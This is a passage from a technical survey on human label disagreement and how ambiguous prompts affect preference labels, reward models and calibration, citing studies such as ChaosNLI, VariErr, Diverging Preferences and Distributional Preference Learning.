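$$M = P(\hat y = y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M^* = P(\hat y \in V).$$

In an experiment with randomly generated data, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual score M underestimates the true performance M\*, and that the gap grows with the share of indeterminate items. For example, if 40% of items have two acceptable answers, a model that always gives an acceptable answer but picks between the two at random will match the key on only 80% of items.

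Finding the valid response set for every item can be expensive, so they also propose bounds on the true performance. Suppose a model matches the key on 700 of 1,000 items, the key's answers are all acceptable, and a sample suggests that 200 items are indeterminate. At most 200 of the mismatches can be acceptable answers, so true performance lies between 70% and 90%. If the developer knows which items are indeterminate, and the model missed the key on 80 of them, the range narrows to 70–78%. One suggested way to find these items is to look for low agreement between raters, but raters can also disagree because an item is hard or because they were careless.

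Accepting several answers fixes accuracy but not the calibration of credits. If both Tbilisi and Atlanta count as correct, the labeller's top answer is always right but still has only 70 credits. The developer could instead add up the credits on all acceptable answers, which gives 100 for the Georgia labeller, 100 for the one who split credits between two primes, and 50 for the one undecided between Germany and Austria.

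A follow-up paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), compared asking raters for one option with asking them to select every reasonable option. It proved that single choices can't reveal which sets of options people find reasonable, even if nobody makes mistakes, unless every possible set has its own option. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no. It could be that 60 find only yes reasonable and 40 find only no reasonable, or that 20 find only yes reasonable and the other 80 find both reasonable and choose at random. Adding a "maybe" option for people who find both reasonable would distinguish the two cases. But four options have 15 possible sets, so asking people to select every reasonable option is more practical than adding an option for each set.

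The loss of information can affect which model a developer trusts. The 2025 study compared five language models as judges of toxic comments, using an existing dataset of single choices. Because the dataset doesn't record which options people found reasonable, Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the judge that scored highest on the usual measure of agreement with people was also the best one. At 30%, the highest-scoring judge matched people's filtering decisions on 55% of comments, while another matched them on 84%. The models are now old, and the size of the gap depends on the assumed percentage.

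A developer can also compare the credits for each item with the spread of people's answers instead of an answer key. Baan and colleagues propose three measures for this. The difference in entropy shows whether a prediction is as divided as the people are. Another shows whether the prediction ranks the options in the same order as people do. The strictest is the distance defined earlier, which compares all the shares. If people split 70–30 between Tbilisi and Atlanta and a labeller predicts 30–70, the entropy difference is zero, but the order is wrong and the distance is 0.4.

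A standard adjustment, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant, looked less effective under these measures. On the sentence pairs with 100 votes each, it cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced both the number of very large errors and the number of pairs with almost no error. To set a realistic target, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and used their shares as predictions. The model's errors remained far larger than those of the samples.

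This approach needs many votes per item. Guerdan and colleagues warn that vote shares are a meaningful standard only if the raters resemble the model's eventual users and make no errors. A pool of American labellers would probably give Atlanta more votes than a European pool would, even if both groups knew capitals equally well.

### How much disagreement is real

Vote shares are worth reproducing only if they reflect real differences in how people understand an item. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In these studies, people mostly chose labels or moved sliders instead of allocating credits.

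Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected slider ratings for 496 pairs of sentences, averaging 39 usable ratings per pair. If people agreed and differed only by random error, the ratings for a pair should form one cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then tested which better predicted the ten they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. The extra clusters generally improved predictions of the held-back ratings, which they would not have done if they reflected only random error. In one case, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

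More context did not reduce disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people related words on their own, in sentences and in whole paragraphs. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The extra effort of reading longer texts could explain some of the increase. But tired or careless reading should scatter ratings without creating clusters, and the advantage of fitting several clusters was also larger for sentences and paragraphs than for words.

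A larger study tested whether disagreement persists when many more people answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 464,500 labels for a dataset called ChaosNLI, about 100 for each of 4,645 items. Two of its three parts consist of pairs on which only three of five earlier labellers had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of pairs in one of these parts and 32% in the other. In the third part, where each old label came from one person, the new majority differed from the old label for 11% of items.

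These changes could have happened even if the old labellers were careful. If 60% of people would choose one of two labels, a vote of five people will favour the other label 32% of the time by chance. The splits that remained among 100 people are better evidence of real disagreement. For example, people split 50–50 on whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". Nie and colleagues tested workers before hiring them and kept checking them on items with clear answers. The workers averaged about 92% accuracy on those items, and errors at that rate couldn't turn a clear answer into an even split.

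However, the instructions told workers who felt uncertain to choose the category they thought best. An even split could therefore come from two confident groups or from 100 people who were all unsure about the item. Credit allocations could have distinguished these cases.

Wording alone can cause a lot of disagreement between labelers. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had linguistics students label *AmbiEnt*, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs. The students also rewrote the ambiguous pairs, 35.2% of the dataset, once for each reading. Nine crowd workers judged each ambiguous pair before and after the rewriting. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

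For one pair of sentences, workers judged whether "John and Anna are married" is compatible with "John and Anna are not a couple". Five workers chose "neither" and four chose "contradicts". When the first sentence said that they were married to each other, all nine chose "contradicts". When it said only that both were married, seven chose "neither".

Most workers could see more than one reading. On average, 93.7% of them accepted every true reading of a sentence as possible. They were lenient, though, since they also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases of the original. The researchers had looked for sentences likely to be ambiguous, so the results don't show how common ambiguity is in ordinary labelling. Rewriting may have worked where Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's longer context did not because it supplied exactly the detail that people had been filling in differently.

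Some disagreement is still error. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated error from acceptable disagreement by asking labellers to judge their own earlier work. Four people labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could give several labels per item and wrote an explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, each person reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

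| Labels kept | Different labels across 500 items | Average per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own authors | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most of the other labellers | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By this test, about 15% of the labels were errors, yet many items still had more than one valid label. Agreement rose partly because the method removes labels that other labellers reject. Labellers also saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, which may have persuaded some to abandon a defensible answer. In one example, a text puts the price of a newspaper insert as low as 5 or 6 cents, and a labeller first thought this contradicted a price of up to $5. The labeller later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three labellers accepted it.

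Disagreement also looks different when people share a reading and differ only about how likely something is. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), 25 to 30 people rated the likelihood of each of 210 everyday inferences from 0 to 100, such as that crops perished after a drought. A statistical test found no clear evidence of more than one peak in the ratings for any item. With so few ratings per item, the test could have missed a small second group. Still, the contrast with Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's two clusters suggests that ambiguous wording is one source of sharply divided answers.

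The ratings varied most for items near the middle of the scale, and people did not closely agree on a medium likelihood for any item. An average of 50 therefore came from a wide range of individual ratings. Still, when new groups rated 30 of the items, their averages correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher. A developer who averages credits may similarly get a repeatable 50–50 result that few labellers would have given.

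### Error or information

Researchers who treat disagreement as error usually assume that each item has one true label, which enough votes will reveal. That assumption fits most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, which had only one cluster, and the labels that people withdrew in *VariErr*. Researchers who treat disagreement as information argue that a majority vote throws away valid answers. The pairs with a second cluster and the items on which 100 people split evenly support this argument. Several of these studies used items selected because people had disagreed on them or were likely to, so the results can't show which explanation applies to most labels.

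Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine the two views in a statistical model. If there is one truth for everyone, the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error caused by the item, $\rho_i$ is the person's lasting tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary error. In the Georgia question, $\beta_j$ comes from the unclear wording, $\rho_i$ from an American's habit of thinking of the state, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ from a misclick. Under this equation, the American's "Atlanta" is still a mistake if the true label is Tbilisi. In an extended version, the true label can differ between people, so "Atlanta" can be correct for someone who reads the question as being about the state.

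Chew and colleagues applied the framework to *VariErr* and found evidence for all three kinds of error and for differences in what is true for each person. They also offer a test of whether a single truth or individual truths fit a task better. Combining votes is reasonable if a single truth fits, but if individual truths fit, a developer may need to model the spread of answers or the views of particular people.

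### Whether one person's doubt predicts disagreement

Credit allocations would be especially useful if one labeller's doubt could stand in for the disagreement of a crowd. Mathematically, the two are separate. Let $p_k^{(m)}$ be labeller m's share on option k and $\bar p_k$ the average over M labellers. Then

$$1-\sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\Bigl(1-\sum_k (p_k^{(m)})^2\Bigr)}_{\text{doubt within labellers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k\bigl(p_k^{(m)}-\bar p_k\bigr)^2}_{\text{differences between labellers}}$$

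The left side measures how divided the average allocation is. It is 0.5 for all three groups in the table because each averages 50–50 on the Georgia question.

| Allocations to Tbilisi and Atlanta | Doubt within labellers | Differences between labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 50–50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half give 80–20, half give 20–80 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Half give 100–0, half give 0–100 | 0 | 0.50 |

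Single choices put the whole 0.5 into the last column, whatever the labellers believed. With credits, a developer can tell whether labellers are individually unsure or disagree with each other, as long as several people label each item. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating low confidence as a sign of noise in the measurement and disagreement as a sign of uncertainty in the item itself. Even fully confident and reliable labellers may disagree.

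In practice, doubt and disagreement tend to occur together. In *Decomposing Generalization* (2019), a study of how people interpret statements about particular or general events, pairs of labellers agreed more often when both were confident. *Emotion Ratings* (2021) also found that disagreement about emotions in text fell as confidence rose. Its labellers also rated how intense each emotion was, and the researchers suggest that people may confuse a strong emotion with a confident judgement.

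*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for different levels of disagreement. Five people judged whether 225 statements followed from a written description, and later whether they followed from the photograph it described. Each time they gave a label, an explanation and a confidence rating from 1 to 6.

| How the five labels divided | Mean confidence, text | Mean confidence, photograph | Items (text / photograph) |
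|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5.39 | 5.41 | 105 / 92 |
| 4–1 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 68 / 68 |
| 3–2 | 4.67 | 4.76 | 39 / 46 |
| 3–1–1 | 4.82 | 4.69 | 9 / 11 |
| 2–2–1 | 4.75 | 4.62 | 4 / 8 |

Confidence was only slightly lower on divided items. When five labels split 3–2, two of the labellers picked at random have only a 40% chance of agreeing, yet mean confidence was 4.67 out of 6. The scale doesn't measure probability, so these numbers can't give a calibration error, but they suggest that many people were confident in competing interpretations. The averages also combine the confidence of all five labellers, so one person's rating would probably predict disagreement less well than the average does.

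The wording of the question may strengthen the link. Collins and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the uncertainty in their labels and the uncertainty in actual votes, but they had told their labellers to predict other people's answers. Following that instruction means considering interpretations other than one's own. Someone who is asked only for their own confidence, and has thought only of the country, has no reason to leave any credits for Atlanta.

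## How ambiguous prompts distort preference labels and reward models

Developers train many language models on comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses, and either picks the better response or divides credits between them. When a prompt is ambiguous, labellers who read it differently judge the same responses as answers to different questions. The reward model receives only the prompt and the responses, so it has to fit all of their labels with a single score for each response.

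### From a comparison to a score

Let d be the score of A minus the score of B, so that the Bradley–Terry chance of preferring A is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. If a labeller puts a share q of the credits on A, the training loss for that label is

$$\ell(d) = -q\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr).$$

A labeller who simply picks A has q = 1. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, which gives

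$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For a given d, the loss is linear in q, so when several labellers judge the same pair, only their average share affects the result.

Researchers ran into trouble with ambiguous tasks early on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model at OpenAI to continue stories cheerfully and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, among other tasks. Labellers picked the best of four texts, and training the reward model raised the chosen text's score relative to the other three. With only two texts, the training loss would be the Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows how often two people picked the same text.

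| Who judged | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

Ziegler and colleagues explain that a summary can be accurate but leave out something important, or complete but repetitive. Labellers have to weigh such faults against one another, and honest people weigh them differently. Careless labellers are therefore hard to spot, because careful ones also disagree with one another.

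In an earlier version of the task, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10, which could in principle have provided more information. But good labellers used the scale differently from one another, scores could bunch at a few values such as 7 and 8, and ratings drifted as the model's output changed.

Loose instructions also affected what a summarisation model learned. Researchers told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences most of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

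### A split and a mild preference get the same score

Suppose 100 labellers compare a short answer, A, with a long one, B. On one prompt, 60 strongly prefer A and give it all their credits, while the other 40 strongly prefer B. On another prompt, all 100 slightly prefer A and give it 60 credits each.

| | Divided labellers | Mild shared preference |
|---|---|---|
| Average credits on A | 60 | 60 |
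| Score difference | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Doubt within labellers | 0 | 0.48 |
| Differences between labellers | 0.48 | 0 |
| People who get the answer they prefer if the model gives A | 60% | 100% |

The score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in both cases. The credits differ between the two prompts, as the middle rows show, but the loss uses only their average.

The next stage of training can make this much worse. The developer trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues give the optimal solution, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is its score and β is the weight of the penalty. If A and B were equally likely at first, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. The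 98% rate does little harm if everyone mildly prefers A, but if users are divided, the 40% who strongly dislike A almost always get it.

Single choices would distinguish these two prompts, but they would also make the mild preference look unanimous, and the score difference would grow without limit. Replacing the votes with the majority's choice would make the prompts indistinguishable again, since A wins on both.

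### Why people prefer different responses

Labelers are often divided in real data. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two datasets whose developers had released only the combined labels. Most of the prompts came from real users of language models.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
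| Labellers per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Label | Which response is better, and whether slightly or significantly, or a tie | A separate score from 1 to 5 for each response |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

A pair counted as diverging if labellers disagreed about which response was better, unless every labeller either had only a slight preference or called it a tie. The researchers studied 100 such pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6).

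| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
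| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes. They are also rough estimates. For example, a 20% share in a sample of 100 has a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%.

A prompt is underspecified when both responses address a valid reading of it. For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced the model as a robust and scalable server, while the other showed a command line ready for input. Underspecified prompts account for about a fifth of the diverging pairs, or roughly 5% to 8% of all pairs in the two datasets.

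A broader definition of ambiguity would give a much higher figure. Annotators often disagree about length because the prompt doesn't say how much detail the user wants, and about complexity because it doesn't say how much the user already knows. Errors played a part in only 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs, so most of the disagreements shouldn't be treated as mistakes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every individual label. The table gives the average probability, on held-out pairs, that the higher-scoring response beats the other.

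| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labeller rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most labellers called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences both ways | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A reward model that matched the votes would give probabilities near 1 in the top row and much closer to 0.5 for diverging pairs. These models were about equally decisive on both. Training on every label lowered the probabilities, but by nearly as much for agreed pairs as for diverging ones. The 60–40 example is therefore too favorable to reward models, because it assumes that they learn the average share for each prompt, when in practice they have to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide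 people. The test sets contained only 178 and 147 diverging pairs, so small differences between rows mean little.

In a smaller experiment on prompts with one or several acceptable answers, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024, *Beyond the Binary*) asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs of responses, how many of 10 people would prefer each response. This is close to a credit allocation, though the estimates are of other people's preferences. The predictions of a widely used reward model correlated with the averaged estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The average gap between predicted and estimated shares was 16 percentage points with one correct answer and 26 with several.

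Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and changed the loss to require a larger score difference the more the votes agreed. The extra difference, called a margin, was 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 6–4 vote and 0 for an even one. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, a small gain for 106 pairs, and barely changed on the other prompts.

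### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two responses, a reward model can favour one that most people would not choose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this by hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive. Hidden context includes how a labeller interprets the prompt, their tastes, and how they understood the instructions.

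Bradley–Terry training with hidden context provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means a response's average chance of winning a comparison with another response. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and each response's score can take any value.

The main step is short. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of people who prefer response a to response b. At the lowest loss, changing the score of a slightly makes no difference, which requires

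$$\sum_{b \neq a}\sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}.$$

The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. Adding the constant σ(0) to the left side gives a sum over all responses that rises with $r_a$. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. (The full proof also adds a small term to keep scores finite.)

Suppose 60% of people who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the country and 40% mean the US state. The labellers compare three responses: "Tbilisi", "Atlanta", and a rambling answer that also arrives at Atlanta. Those who mean the country prefer "Tbilisi" to both others, while those who mean the state prefer both Atlanta answers to "Tbilisi". Everyone prefers the plain "Atlanta" to the rambling answer.

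| Response | Wins against Tbilisi | Wins against Atlanta | Wins against rambling Atlanta | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Atlanta | 40% | | 100% | **70%** | **0.31** |
| Rambling Atlanta | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

"Atlanta" gets the highest score, although 60% of people want Tbilisi and "Tbilisi" beats each of the other responses in a direct comparison. The scores imply that 58% of people prefer "Atlanta" to "Tbilisi", when only 40% do. This happens because the rambling answer gives "Atlanta" an easy win, and without it "Tbilisi" would come first. The order can therefore depend on which responses the developer happened to collect for each reading.

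Labellers can also gain by misreporting. If the labellers who mean the country claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the plain "Atlanta", the averages would become 60% for "Tbilisi", 40% for "Atlanta" and 50% for the rambling answer, and "Tbilisi" would win.

In real datasets, many prompts have only two responses, in which case the Borda count is just a majority vote. Reward models also apply what they learn from one prompt to others, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't show how often the order is wrong in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to another difference from elections, which have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible responses that change during training.

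Following the majority can also lead to the wrong outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, most of whose users have high incomes. These users find information about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, slightly annoying. Suppose each of them loses 1 point of benefit from seeing it, while the 20% of users with low incomes gain 10 points each. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but 80% of labels favour leaving the information out.

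No method can reliably fix this using comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which response has the highest average benefit.

They also show that the problem does not arise if hidden context acts like ordinary random error, independent and with the same distribution for every response. In that case, the scores rank responses by their average benefit. Tiredness and misclicks might roughly fit that description, but an ambiguous prompt doesn't, because the reading that lowers the value of "Tbilisi" raises the value of "Atlanta".

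### When guessing scores better than asking

A good response to an ambiguous prompt is often a question about what the user meant. Standard comparisons can put such a question at a disadvantage because the labeller judges only the next message. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Georgia, and 60% of labellers mean the country. They may prefer an immediate "Tbilisi" to being asked which Georgia they mean, while the other 40% would prefer the question to a wrong answer. The guess would then score 0.41 higher than the question, even though the question could get everyone the right capital after one more message and the guess is right for only 60%.

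Labellers who notice only one reading of the prompt have even less reason to choose a clarifying question, because it seems to ask for something they have already said.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests labelling a clarifying question only after seeing the final answers it leads to. For each interpretation of the prompt, a user answers the question and the model then gives its final answer. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted, and a direct answer is scored in the same way. In the Georgia example, the question would score 1.0 and the direct answer "Tbilisi" would score 0.6. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions.

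They tested this with small language models on 1,960 factual questions. People had identified 1,172 of these as ambiguous, with 3.7 acceptable answers on average. Other language models simulated the users. The comparison method used an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a system finds more of the expected answers and adds fewer wrong ones.

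| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, no preference labels | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, one-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, labels after the next turn | **32.8** | **36.5** | **33.9** |
| Choose whether to ask, labels after the next turn | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels based on the final answer picked out more useful questions than the one-turn reward model did. Deciding when to ask was harder. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask a question did so 56% of the time, but its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous in only 53.7% of cases. Choosing at random at the same rate would have matched in 52.1%.

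Some of the improvement may have little to do with ambiguity. With Llama 2, always asking a clarifying question raised F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that people considered clear. The simulated user knew the expected answer and could have hinted at it, although Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer itself.

Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that models rarely ask clarifying questions likely because human labellers mark them down, but the experiment also doesn't show this. The evidence is more direct for language models used as judges. In *Diverging Preferences*, a judge model gave responses to underspecified prompts an average of 8.5 out of 10 if they covered several readings, but 6.9 if they asked for clarification. The researchers also found six underspecified prompts in a public benchmark where one of the competing models had asked a clarifying question, and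 that model lost on five of them. Developers who use such judges to produce labels could therefore discourage models from asking questions, even if people would welcome them.

### Predicting a spread of scores

One remedy is to let the reward model predict how much a response's value varies between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a bell curve of scores with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

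$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The results for a single pair of responses can't distinguish a split among raters from a mild preference they share. A 60–40 result fits a mean difference of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 as well as it fits a mean difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The model has to learn the spread from comparisons with other responses or from similar prompts.

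Labels that record the strength of each preference can distinguish mild agreement from strong disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* treats a score difference below 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. If everyone slightly prefers A, the best fit is a narrow distribution of score differences centred near 1. If 60% significantly prefer A and 40% significantly prefer B, only a wide distribution comes close to fitting the labels. Credit allocations could serve the same purpose if the developer keeps each labeller's credits instead of averaging them.

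Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how well different reward models identify strongly diverging pairs. The table gives the probability that a model rates a random diverging pair as more divided than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
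| Spread of scores, choices only | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Spread of scores, strength of preference | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of each rating from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.65 |

Using the strength of preferences helped without making the models worse at predicting which response a labeller would choose. But even the best result is too weak for a developer to rely on when deciding which individual prompts are ambiguous.

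A predicted spread can still be useful in training. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward models which instruction applied. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that predicted a spread of scores preferred it 32% of the time when responses were compared by their average score, but only 13% when they were compared by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. This model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

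The improvement came from avoiding responses that some labellers would strongly reject. For the prompt that divides people over length, the same rule might favour a medium-length answer. It would help less with the question about the capital of Georgia, because any answer that names only one city is wrong for anyone who has the other Georgia in mind.

### Ensembles and judges that match the split

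Several reward models can together represent people's disagreements without combining their views into one score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, three of five equally weighted models should too. They call this pairwise calibration, and measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

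Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can take an impractical amount of computing, but a small ensemble can be close to calibrated. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. In practice, they add one model at a time and train each to correct the remaining error.

On four datasets, three of them with human labels, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than is possible for a single model that always sides with one response. When the labels for a pair split 60–40, such a model has an error of at least 0.16. This standard is easy to beat because it ignores the probability that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also provides, and a single model that predicts 60% would have no error on that pair. The advantage of an ensemble is that each member takes a consistent position, so the developer can train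 a separate language model on each member.

If its labels are averaged credits, the ensemble also can't distinguish disagreement among labellers from a mild preference they share. When A averages 60 credits, only three of five models will prefer it, even if every labeller agreed that A was slightly better.

How the developer uses the ensemble matters even more for ambiguous prompts. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, combining them into one, letting users choose a model, or picking a model at random according to its weight. Random selection produces variety, which suits creative writing, but it is a poor way to guess what someone meant. If 60% of users mean the country Georgia and the system answers "Tbilisi" 60% of the time, it will be right for 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users, whereas always answering "Tbilisi" would be right for 60%.

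The members of an ensemble also don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because different populations can produce the same pairwise votes. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. But nobody in the first population likes B best, while a third of people in the second do. Asking people to rank all three responses would reveal the difference. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such three-way preferences are necessary when labellers differ in ways the data doesn't record. Their work concerns methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

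A developer who needs only the vote share can train a judge model to estimate it. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give the probability that response B is better. One method used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and another used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The second method gave the judge a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where p was its probability and y was 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. Since this is a proper scoring rule, giving the true vote share earns the highest expected reward, even though each prompt has only one vote.

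For the same number of votes, using more prompts with one vote each worked better than using fewer prompts with ten votes each. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the one-vote method had an average squared error of 0.076 against the vote shares, compared with 0.097 for the ten-vote method and 0.107 for the untrained model when it reasoned before answering. Calibration improved less consistently. The one-vote method's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.088, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.087, though with another base model ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.102.

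The votes in these tests came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas. Li and colleagues also compared their judges with people on 1,000 items, but measured only how often the judges matched the majority of three labellers. The results therefore don't show whether the judges' stated probabilities match how people's votes divide. If its target were the average credit, even a perfect judge of this kind would report 60% both when people were split and when they shared a mild preference.

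### Stating the context before comparing

The remaining approach is to make the hidden context explicit. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the judgement into two steps. The reward model first receives or infers a context, such as the user's purpose or level of knowledge, and then compares the responses in that context. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, so the preference between two responses can reverse depending on who is asking.

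They show that the total error is at most the sum of an error in judging the responses and an error in inferring the context. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true score difference in context z, $\hat\Delta_z$ the model's estimate of it, and p(z) and $\hat p(z)$ the true and estimated probabilities of that context. Then

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z)-\hat p(z)|.$$

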